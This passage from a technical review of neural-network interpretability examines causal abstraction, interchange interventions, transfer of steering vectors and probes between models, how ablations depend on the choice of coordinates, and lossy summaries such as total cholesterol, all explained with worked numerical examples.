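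They also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the equality task. The search could not raise the accuracy when the hidden layers were small, but it did when they were far wider than the 16-number input, because wider layers contain much more random structure that a rotation can use. A high score in a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence than the same score in a narrow one.

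An average score also doesn't show which inputs the high-level model describes well. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a trained rotation to swap a one-dimensional block between every pair of inputs, in both directions. It links two inputs only if both swaps succeed, then looks for tightly linked clusters. These clusters separate the inputs that the high-level model describes well from the rest.

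### Swaps between separately trained networks

Two separately trained networks don't share a state, and their layers may have different widths, so there may be no invertible recoding between them. But they might still have corresponding blocks. One common test is model stitching, in which researchers train a map from a layer of one network to a layer of another, and the second network completes the computation. If the combined network performs well, researchers often conclude that the two networks represent the task similarly.

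*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) shows why this can be too lenient. The map may use directions in the first network that have no effect on that network's behaviour. It also replaces the second network's whole hidden vector, so it needs to produce only one workable vector for each behaviour. Grant's alternative extends distributed alignment search by learning one rotation for each network. The experimenter rotates both hidden vectors, copies only the relevant block from one to the other, and then undoes the receiving network's rotation. Training includes swaps within each network and in both directions between them, which helps to separate the block from irrelevant activity.

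The difference shows up in small recurrent networks that count objects. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and then produce the same number of response tokens. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-two map, which passes on only two dimensions. The block swaps needed about four dimensions, as did the ordinary search within one network.

Grant also trained recurrent networks to give the count's remainder after division by 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Each network had a block for number that worked within that network, but the blocks were not fully interchangeable across tasks. So even if two networks each have a number variable, an edit that works in one may not work in the other.

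Correlations can miss such differences. Standard similarity measures gave fairly high values for the hidden states of a recurrent counting network and a transformer trained on the same task, but block swaps mostly failed. Earlier research had found that the transformer recomputes the count at each step instead of carrying it forward, so one would not expect changing a single hidden state to have the same effect as in the recurrent network.

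### Comparing algorithms without naming them

All these methods need a proposed high-level variable, or at least a behaviour to transfer. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without first specifying that algorithm. They consider two algorithms equivalent if the same networks can implement both.

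Congruity is meant to measure whether two networks share an algorithm. Computing it requires variants of each network, made by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. The test is whether a network's hidden representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other more accurately. If the networks share an algorithm, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. Congruity is 1 in that case and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

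They calibrated the score on the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

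They next compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits, or sets of components, to complete this task. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

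A third test compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend largely on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds that relate the similarity of two networks' representations to the distance between their algorithms. These bounds assume, among other things, that the networks' outputs are close and that their representations have enough linear structure. The bounds become uninformative for an algorithm that very different networks can implement. In the GPT-2 and Pythia test, the researchers used published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter, so the comparison depended on earlier interpretive work. A high score also doesn't provide a map for carrying an intervention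 from one network to the other.

### Carrying steering vectors across models

Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour, is the intervention researchers have most often tried to move between language models. The block theorem doesn't cover steering, because it shifts a state instead of setting a block, but the translation rule is simple. Suppose the map from one model's layer to another's is x → Ax + p. Adding v to x changes the result by A(x + v) + p − (Ax + p). The offset p cancels, so the translated steering vector is Av.

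Researchers have not always followed this rule. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which uses small models to steer larger ones, translates a steering vector v to Av + p. Unless p is negligible, this adds the same offset to every steering vector, whatever its concept. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) avoids the problem with a map that has no offset, fitted to the vectors that two models use to score output tokens. In most cases, translated vectors from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter version much as the originals had steered the smaller models.

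Transfer can work much better for some concepts than for others. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took vectors that change the language of a response and transferred them between two sizes of Gemma 2. Some worked nearly as well as the receiving model's own vectors, and others hardly worked at all. Results were better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

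Transfer between model families is harder still. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral text, then used them to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. They set the steering strengths so that the vectors being compared disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes, while transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of its own vectors. Steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons.

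However, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral text, so part of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences in how the models use the concepts.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) started from the effects of an intervention instead of activations. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation between two models' directions on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Across 56 pairs of language models, a transferred vector's side effects on other words correlated with those of the receiving model's own vector at 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. These correlations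 were about 92% of what the best unrestricted linear map achieved.

The rotated vectors also worked on images. The researchers took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one half of a picture of two dogs in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant only in that half. In 92% of tests on a larger set of object pairs, such edits changed the answer only for the intended half.

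Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which might explain the match, so the researchers also tested image classifiers trained without text. Vectors still transferred in both directions for all 437 pairs of models, but they had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and about two-thirds of that effect was shared with closely related classes.

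## Zeros, angles and probe directions under a change of coordinates

Edits can also go wrong within a single network, even when a recoding only moves the zero or changes the units and leaves every output the same. For example, if a unit has activation h = 6 and the output is y = 3h = 18, setting h to 0 lowers y by 18. Recoding the activation as h' = h − 5 and adjusting the next layer's bias to match gives y = 3h' + 15. On the same input, h' is 1 and y is still 18, but setting h' to 0 lowers y by only 3.

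### The position of zero

In the second experiment, h' = 0 corresponds to h = 5. The transported version of "set h to 0" is "set h' to −5", a value researchers would have no reason to choose as neutral. A unit's measured importance under zero ablation therefore depends partly on where the coordinate system places zero.

Mean ablation avoids this problem. If h averages 4 over a dataset, h' averages −1, and both experimenters get y = 12. The same holds for any affine recoding h' = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift, because the average of h' is A times the average of h, plus t. This works for ablating a whole layer, or a block that the recoding doesn't mix with the rest of the layer.

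Non-linear recodings don't generally preserve averages. Suppose h is 2 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, so its average is 4. The recoding h' = h³ is invertible, but its values are 8 and 216, and their average of 112 decodes to about 4.8.

TransformerLens, a software library for experiments on the internals of language models, can move the zero in this way when it prepares a model. An attention head, the component that lets one position in a text draw on others, takes a weighted average of "value" vectors. Every value vector includes the same bias and the weights add up to 1, so the average includes that bias exactly once. The library can therefore take the bias out of the head and add its effect to the output bias of the whole layer, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

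In the toy example, h would be the head's averaged value, 5 the bias, and 3 the head's output weight. Zeroing the head removes 18 before this processing and 3 after it, because the other 15 now belongs to the layer. Mean ablation gives the same result before and after the processing.

Earlier versions of the library processed weights by default, but version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing. Its migration guide calls this the biggest behavioural change. Old names for points in the network still work, so a script that zeroes activations could run without errors after an upgrade but give different results.

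The layers of a transformer add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. In many models, each layer first subtracts the average of that vector's entries, so the average has no effect on what the layers compute, and the TransformerLens library can remove it. Removing it can change the vector's measured length. The library's *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends removing the average before measuring length, because this gives the residual stream "a meaningful zero".

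The library can also subtract a common amount from the scores of all possible next words, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. This subtraction can change an ablation's effect on the score for "Mary", but not its effect on the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

### Units, axes and right angles

A change of units leaves zero fixed but changes what "add 1" means. If h' = 10h, adding 1 to h' adds only 0.1 to h. Models can differ greatly in scale. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per unit within a class of texts was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. They set steering strengths so that different vectors disturb predictions on unrelated text equally. This rule doesn't depend on the units, because the disturbance is measured in the model's outputs.

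Published methods use different conventions for steering strength. According to Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, one well-known steering method normalises its vectors across behaviours, while another keeps the lengths that come from the activations, so the same coefficient describes different edits. A third method scales its vector by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, so the edit correctly becomes ten times larger when the whole layer does.

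The effect of ablating a single unit depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a layer has h = (5, 0) and the output is y = h1. Rotating the axes gives r1 = 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 and r2 = −0.8·h1 + 0.6·h2. The state becomes (3, −4), and the output is y = 0.6·r1 − 0.8·r2, which is still 5. In the original axes, zeroing the first unit reduces y from 5 to 0, and zeroing the second has no effect. In the rotated axes, zeroing the first coordinate lowers y by 1.8, and zeroing the second lowers it by 3.2.

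Mean ablation doesn't help, because each experimenter still holds a different coordinate fixed. A researcher who ablates single neurons needs a reason to think neurons are the right axes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls this assumption the privileged bases hypothesis and describes most of the evidence for it as indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with individual neurons.

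Another common operation removes a direction by orthogonal projection. To remove v from h, the experimenter subtracts the multiple of v that leaves the result orthogonal to v. With h = (4, 2) and v = (1, 1), that multiple is 3 and the result is (1, −1). If the second unit is measured on a scale ten times finer, the state becomes (4, 20) and the direction becomes (1, 10). The multiple is now about 2.02, and the result, converted back to the original scale, is about (1.98, −0.02). Both calculations subtract a multiple of the same vector, but the multiples differ because rescaling a unit changes which vectors are orthogonal.

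In the table, "yes" means that two experimenters who each carry out the operation in their own coordinates always get the same output.

| Operation | Shift of the zero | Same change of units everywhere | Rotation | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the whole layer to zero | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Set the whole layer to its average | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Set one coordinate to zero | no | yes | no | no |
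| Set one coordinate to its average | yes | yes | no | no |
| Add a vector of length 1 in a given direction | yes | no | yes | no |
| Remove a direction by orthogonal projection | no | yes | yes | no |

Yao and colleagues similarly sort common measurements by which recodings preserve them. If one subspace contains another, it still does after any invertible affine recoding. Rotations and uniform changes of units preserve cosines, which measure the angle between two directions. Rotations also preserve the length of a steering vector, but changes of units do not.

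### Two transformation laws

A steering vector and the weights of a linear probe change differently under a recoding h' = Ah, although both are lists of numbers with one entry per unit.

A steering vector s becomes As, by the same rule as for transfer between models: A(h + s) = h' + As.

A probe with weights w computes the score wᵀh. Since h = A⁻¹h', this score equals wᵀA⁻¹h' = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀh', where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The probe therefore needs the weights A⁻ᵀw to give the same score from h'.

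The product of the probe direction w and the steering vector s doesn't change under a change of coordinates A, because (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(As) = wᵀs. This product is the amount by which the steering vector raises the probe's score. The lengths of w and s and the angle between them can change.

Let A = diag(1, 10), the same change of units as before, and let a probe have weights w = (1, 1). In the new coordinates, its weights are (1, 0.1). Suppose two experimenters "steer along the probe weights", one in each coordinate system. The first adds (1, 1) in the old coordinates. The second adds (1, 0.1) in the new coordinates, which is (1, 0.01) in the old ones. If the output were the second activation, measured in the old units, the first edit would raise it by 1 and the second by 0.01. Scaling the vectors to equal length wouldn't make the edits match, because they point in different directions. To repeat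 the first edit, the second experimenter should have added A(1, 1) = (1, 10) in the new coordinates.

Perhaps a cleverer rule could turn probe weights into a steering vector in every coordinate system. Yao and colleagues prove that, if the layer has at least two dimensions, no such rule exists except the useless one that always returns zero. The two-dimensional case is short:

1. Take w = (1, 0), a probe that reads off the first coordinate.
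2. Recode the layer so that the first coordinate stays the same and the second becomes a·h1 + b·h2, with b not zero. The probe's weights are still (1, 0).
3. The rule sees only the weights, so it must return the same vector, (s1, s2), before and after the recoding.
4. By the steering law, the second entry must also become a·s1 + b·s2. This equals s2 for every choice of a and b only if s1 and s2 are both zero.

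A researcher therefore has to supply something besides the weights. If only rotations count as changes of description, activation vectors and probe weights transform in the same way, because A⁻ᵀ = A for a rotation A. Steering along probe weights is then well defined, but this assumes that the original units and right angles are meaningful.

Training a probe often introduces the same assumption unnoticed. Many training methods penalise large weights. If the second unit is on a finer scale, it needs a smaller weight to contribute as much to the score. Using it then incurs a smaller penalty, so training may find a different probe. Yao and colleagues point out a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to minimise the squared error in reconstructing the activations. Rescaling individual units changes which errors count most.

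The two laws also give a coordinate-independent way to remove a direction. Given a steering vector s and a probe w, replacing the state h by h − s(w·h)/(w·s) moves it along s until the probe's score is zero. The result is the same in every linear coordinate system. Orthogonal projection is the special case in which s and w are the same list of numbers.

Yao and colleagues discuss a study of refusal in language models by Arditi and colleagues, who added one vector to the activations in some experiments and projected it out in others. Both edits worked, and Arditi and colleagues took this as evidence for a single refusal direction. But projection also uses the vector as a probe, so the success of both edits doesn't show, without a further assumption, that they concern the same object.

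The queries and keys in an attention head follow these laws. The head compares a query vector q with a key vector k by computing q·k, so the query acts on the key as probe weights act on an activation. In the standard form of attention, multiplying all keys by an invertible matrix and all queries by its inverse transpose leaves every q·k, and hence the model's outputs, unchanged, but it can greatly change the angle between two keys.

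Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. With this method, two models that compute the same function could discard the keys for different words. Yao and colleagues question only the use of angles and lengths to explain why KeyDiff works, not how well it works.

One could reply that the angles are a fact about the particular weights that training produced. Yao and colleagues accept this, but ask researchers to show that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing any broader conclusion.

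### Decoder weights in brain imaging

Neuroscientists met the difference between reading a signal and producing it when they tried to interpret decoders, the probes of brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

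- x1 = signal + noise
- x2 = noise

Subtracting the second sensor's reading from the first sensor's recovers the signal, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). The weights are equal in size, although the second sensor's reading contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Adding the weights (1, −1) to the sensor readings would also be a poor way to edit the signal, because it raises the signal by 2 and lowers the noise by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises the signal by 1 and leaves the noise unchanged.

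Haufe and colleagues recover that direction by multiplying the weights w by the data's covariance matrix Σ. Suppose the signal and noise are independent, with variances 1 and 4. Then x1 has variance 5, x2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 4, so Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one sensor and the decoder's output. They call the result an activation pattern and prove that, up to scale, it is the only pattern that leaves the unexplained part of the data uncorrelated with the decoder's output.

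In a second example, two conditions differ by (3, 0) in their average readings, so only the first sensor carries information about the condition. Because the noise in the two sensors is correlated, the best decoder has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative sensor. Using both sensors raises the correlation between the decoder's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues say one can interpret weights directly only if the sensors are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain data.

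The pattern Σw transforms like a steering vector. Under h' = Ah, the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ and the weights become A⁻ᵀw, so their product becomes AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw = A(Σw). In the earlier example with A = diag(1, 10) and w = (1, 1), suppose the two activations are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The pattern is then (1, 1) in the old coordinates. In the new coordinates, the variances are 1 and 100, the weights are (1, 0.1), and the pattern is (1, 10), which is the edit the second experimenter needed.

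This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the covariance matrix supplies information that the weights lack. But using it also makes the pattern depend on the dataset. A pattern shows where a signal appears in the data, which may include places that have no effect on behaviour.

The Fisher discriminant is a standard probe, chosen to separate two classes of text as well as possible relative to their spread. Its weights are Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. Sadeghi and Becker show that the corresponding pattern is proportional to Δμ, which is the most common steering vector for language models.

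### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also look for a way to turn probes into steering vectors, but they use the model's vocabulary. At the last step of a language model, a vector λ represents the text so far and a vector γ represents each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix A and the text vectors by A⁻ᵀ leaves every probability unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it can't determine which angles between word vectors are meaningful.

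Differences between word vectors act as probes. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λ·(γ_queen − γ_king). Park and colleagues assume that such differences point in the same direction for every pair of words that differ only in gender, and use that direction as the probe for gender. A steering vector for gender should raise the probe's output without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as language. They call gender and language causally separable because all four combinations exist, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

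A small example shows why the probe doesn't work as the steering vector. Let the probe for gender be (1, 0) and the probe for language be (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises both scores by 1, whereas adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and doesn't change the language score.

A causal inner product is a rule for measuring angles under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. It has the form γᵀMγ̃, where γ and γ̃ are two concept directions and M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. In the example, M could have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the gender probe by M gives (1, −1), the steering vector we wanted. This works in general because Mγ has a positive product with its own concept's probe and a zero product with the probe of every causally separable concept.

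To estimate M, Park and colleagues use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This matrix changes under a recoding in just the way needed to turn a probe into a steering vector. The method makes several assumptions:

- One can read each concept's value from a single output word.
- Each concept has enough causally separable partners for their probes, together with its own, to span the whole space, which has thousands of dimensions.
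- If one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its values on two causally separable concepts are uncorrelated.
- The vectors come from the last step of the model, where text vectors multiply word vectors directly.

The first assumption excludes many concepts people want to steer. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* notes that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy by pairs of single words.

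The post also disputes the evidence that the resulting angles reflect meaning. Using the same covariance correction on a Gemma model, it finds near-right angles for related categories of animals, as expected, but also for joy and sadness, categories made of random objects, and untrained word vectors. The correction pushes word vectors towards right angles with one another, and random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are almost at right angles anyway. Right angles are therefore weak evidence that M has captured the structure of language. A better test is whether Mγ changes the intended concept and leaves the others unchanged.

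### Testing probe directions as steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions between a good probe and the mean difference. Each direction was (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, normalised, where I is the identity matrix and λ is now a number the experimenter chooses. A small λ gives a direction that takes full account of the spread within each class, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They used the same three models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, as in their transfers between models.

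The detection score is how often a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range across models, and each steering effect is relative to that of the mean difference at equal side effects.

| | Best probe direction | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, both concepts | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering effect, truthfulness | 0.21–0.64 | 1 |
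| Steering effect, sentiment | 0.99–1.11 | 1 |

For both concepts, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction between the mean difference and the best probe steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference. When the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

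The intermediate directions depend on the model's own coordinates, because adding λI adds the same amount for every unit. Repeating the experiment after rescaling individual units would test a different family of directions. So the study shows that people should check these probes before reusing them for steering, but the exact position of the best direction within the family may not mean much.

Sadeghi and Becker followed the two transformation laws when they transferred directions between models. They carried steering vectors with the map from the first model to the second, and probe weights with the transpose of a separate map from the second model to the first. As controls, they tried the wrong law for each, and each kind of vector transferred well only under its own law.

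The mean difference isn't always the better choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) and to answer in plain text. At one layer of Llama 3.1, the mean difference separated the two cases best, but steering along it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530. The score isn't fully reliable, because in one setting with another probe, an automatic check gave 0.276 although 98.3% of the responses were stuck in repetitive loops.

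Other learned directions have steered models successfully. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for answer correctness on 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. The fitting method, partial least squares, uses the covariance between activations and labels, so its direction may be closer to a mean difference than ordinary probe weights are.

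A direction that steers a network well may not be the only place where the network stores the relevant information. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably changed the language several models replied in. Removing it affected the output language in some settings but never completely erased language information.

### Decodable information with no effect

A probe can also fail as a guide to steering because later parts of the network don't use the information it finds. In that case, no change of coordinates or covariance correction will help. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear case in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes one vector for each. They trained it to count up to ten black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. The network has an extra vector, the CLS token,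 that gathers information for the final answer.

Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from different vectors, and used interchange interventions to see which vectors affected the answer. In the final layers, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the vector of a patch containing a shape, but replacing that vector didn't change the answer. In the last layer, replacing it can't change the answer if the network computes its answer from the CLS token alone.

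In the middle layers, by contrast, probes decoded the count from these patches much less accurately, yet swapping one patch's vector could change the answer. In one test, the source image had two shapes and the base image had only one of them. Huang and Chang copied the source's vector for the shared shape into the base run, and the network then output "two". With three or four shapes, such swaps moved the answer towards the source's count but often failed to reach it, which fits the probe results showing that these patches hold only a rough count.

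By the middle layers, the count could be read from the CLS token itself with about 90% accuracy, but replacing the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing new information from the patches into the token in the middle layers.

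## Recodings that lose information or only approximate the network

Most of the recodings so far have an inverse. A summary such as a total or an average has none, because many states give the same value. Setting the summary to a particular value doesn't specify which of the states with that value to produce, and the choice can change the outcome.

### Setting total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the worked example, each kind is either low or high, and total cholesterol depends on how many of the two are high.

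| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

The intervention "set the total to medium" fits both middle rows. In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so the overall rate of heart disease is about 48%. Setting everyone's total to medium with high HDL would lower the rate to 10%, but doing it with high LDL would raise it to 80%. Neither result matches the 61% rate among people whose total is medium without intervention.

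A randomised trial of one drug wouldn't expose the problem, because it would measure only one of the two effects. Its data wouldn't show that another drug could change total cholesterol by the same amount and have the opposite effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines would accept both numbers as an answer, or a probability for each route, or "can't tell", but they call a single number misleading. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, attribute conflicting results from diet experiments to this ambiguity. Some experiments found that raising total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the reverse.

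The ambiguity can also be harmless. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease is 0.1 when both kinds are low, 0.3 when only one is high, and 0.8 when both are high. Setting the total to medium now gives 0.3 whichever kind is high. But the example also includes another disease that depends only on HDL, with a chance of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of setting the total to medium is still ambiguous for that disease.

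Anyone who changes a total must choose how to change its parts, because the total is their sum by definition. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) shows that raising a total with three components leads to a contradiction unless the intervention also disconnects the mechanism of at least one component. Jørgensen and colleagues give a case in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, yet neither "the total causes the disease" nor "the disease causes the total" is a valid causal model.

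### The sum of a layer's activations

The same thing happens in a network with two hidden units and the output y = 3h1 + h2. Let the summary be s = h1 + h2. In the state (h1, h2) = (3, 2), s is 5 and y is 11. An experimenter could set s to 7 by raising h1, which gives the state (5, 2) and y = 17, or by raising h2, which gives (3, 4) and y = 13.

An experimenter can raise the sum by Δ in infinitely many other ways, by adding (Δ + c, −c) to the two units for any number c. This changes the output by 3Δ + 2c. With Δ = 2 and c = −3, the state becomes (2, 5) and the output stays at 11. The sum can therefore appear to have a large effect on the output or none, depending on the choice of c. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use edits of this form to argue that an intervention on an average is not well defined. They believe that many everyday causal claims concern such aggregates, and that the effect often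 depends so much on how the change is made that it is hard to find any valid consistency condition.

The earlier recoding also contained this sum, called u, but there "set u to 7" had a definite meaning because the second variable, v = h2, stayed fixed at 2. The instruction therefore selected (5, 2). Dropping v loses information, and "set u to 7" then no longer determines both h1 and h2.

### When a many-to-one recoding is exact

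An invertible recoding always has the intervention map ω that an exact transformation needs. If the state map τ is many-to-one, there may be no suitable ω, because the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues limits which interventions ω can group together. If ω maps two low-level interventions i and j to the same high-level intervention, then τ must map their outcomes to the same result, which is the high-level model's single prediction. The low-level outcomes may still differ in any way that τ ignores.

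The first cholesterol example fails because two interventions that both count as "set the total to medium" lead to heart disease rates of 0.1 and 0.8. The corresponding requirement on mechanisms is that two low-level values can share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this the abstract invariance condition.

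Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages meet the requirement in one kind of linear layer. Suppose the layer computes z1 = 2w1 + w2 and z2 = w1 + 2w2. Each input unit contributes three times its value to the total output, so z1 + z2 = 3(w1 + w2), however the input total is divided. If instead z2 = 2w1, the output total is 4w1 + w2, and the division matters. In general, every column of the weight matrix must have the same sum. I see no reason why training would produce such weights, so a plain average of a layer is rarely a safe causal variable. The weighted sum 4w1 + w2 would be a better summary in the second case, because it matches what the later computation uses. (Averages of brain signals raise the same issue.)

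The theorem also covers only interventions that set a whole layer. Setting w1 alone leaves w2 free to vary, so the average varies too, and no hard intervention on the average corresponds to this intervention.

A high-level model can match all the outcomes and still be unacceptable because of how it pairs interventions. In another example from Rubenstein and colleagues, x2 always equals −x1 when nobody intervenes, so the sum is always 0. Setting x2 to 0 makes the sum vary with x1. A high-level model whose variable normally varies can reproduce both situations, but only by pairing the low-level "do nothing" with the high-level "set the sum to 0", and the low-level "set x2 to 0" with the high-level "do nothing". The requirement that ω preserve inclusion rules this out, because doing nothing is part of every intervention, so its translation must be part of every intervention's translation.

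### Choosing a low-level intervention

If a summary fails the requirement, a researcher can split it into finer variables, as medicine did with cholesterol, or limit the claim to interventions whose low-level versions all have the same effect. The remaining option is to keep the summary and add a selection rule, which specifies how likely each low-level version of the intervention is.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) illustrates the rule with room heating. In principle, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could set its average temperature to 70°F. A heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the heat more evenly, so predictions can give the extreme cases little weight. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state such a rule explicitly. If doctors change total cholesterol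 only through a few diets with comparable effects on HDL and LDL, replacing the two components with their total causes less error than if any diet were allowed.

As a default, Xia and Bareinboim propose weighting each low-level version by how often it occurs naturally, given the variable's causes. Their example has two cheap insurance plans, one with a 0.9 chance that a claim succeeds and one with a 0.1 chance. The better plan makes up 80% of one company's cheap-plan sales and 20% of the other's. "Choose a cheap plan" therefore gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

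This rule makes the summary usable, but it changes the causal graph. Although the company affects claims only through the plan in the detailed model, the summarised model needs a direct arrow from company to claims, because the company indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. The rule also describes a mixture of actions rather than any particular one. In the first cholesterol example, it gives 61% for "set the total to medium", which would be badly wrong for a drug that works only through HDL.

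Interpretability researchers also use selection rules, though they seldom call them that. In an interchange intervention, the source input determines the low-level state. If the experimenter sets s to 7 by copying the whole layer from another run, one source might give (5, 2) and another (3, 4), so the average effect depends on which sources the experimenter draws. In their autoencoder experiment, Zaghw and colleagues instead took the closest block value with the desired concept value.

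### Average and worst-case error

Beckers and colleagues also measure how far an abstraction is from exact. For each low-level intervention and each input, they apply τ to the low-level outcome and compare the result with the high-level model's prediction. The researcher chooses the distance measure, since different users care about different variables. An abstraction has error at most α if no distance exceeds α, and it is exact if every distance is 0.

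We can apply this to the output y = 3h1 + h2 with the proposed high-level model y = 2s. For s = 7, the model predicts 14. The error is always the difference between h1 and h2.

| State with s = 7 | Actual output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 17 | 3 |
| (4, 3) | 15 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 13 | 1 |
| (2, 5) | 11 | 3 |

The worst-case error over these four states is 3. If a selection rule picks one of the two middle states 90% of the time, the average error is 1.2. If the rule also picks (7, 0) 1% of the time, the worst-case error rises to 7, but the average rises only to about 1.26.

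For probabilistic models, Beckers and colleagues define several measures between these extremes. One averages over inputs but takes the worst low-level intervention. Another also averages over the low-level versions of each high-level intervention, then takes the worst high-level one. They also suggest measuring the probability that the error exceeds a threshold, which suits a researcher who can tolerate many small errors but not a few large ones.

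They warn that if a researcher approximates the low-level model and then summarises it, a small error in the low-level variables may become a large error in the summary, because the distances used to measure error at the two levels may be only weakly related.

### Certifying an average

Interchange-intervention accuracy is an average, and experimenters estimate it from a limited number of trials. They often check the results as they come in and stop when the figure seems good enough, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks the results.

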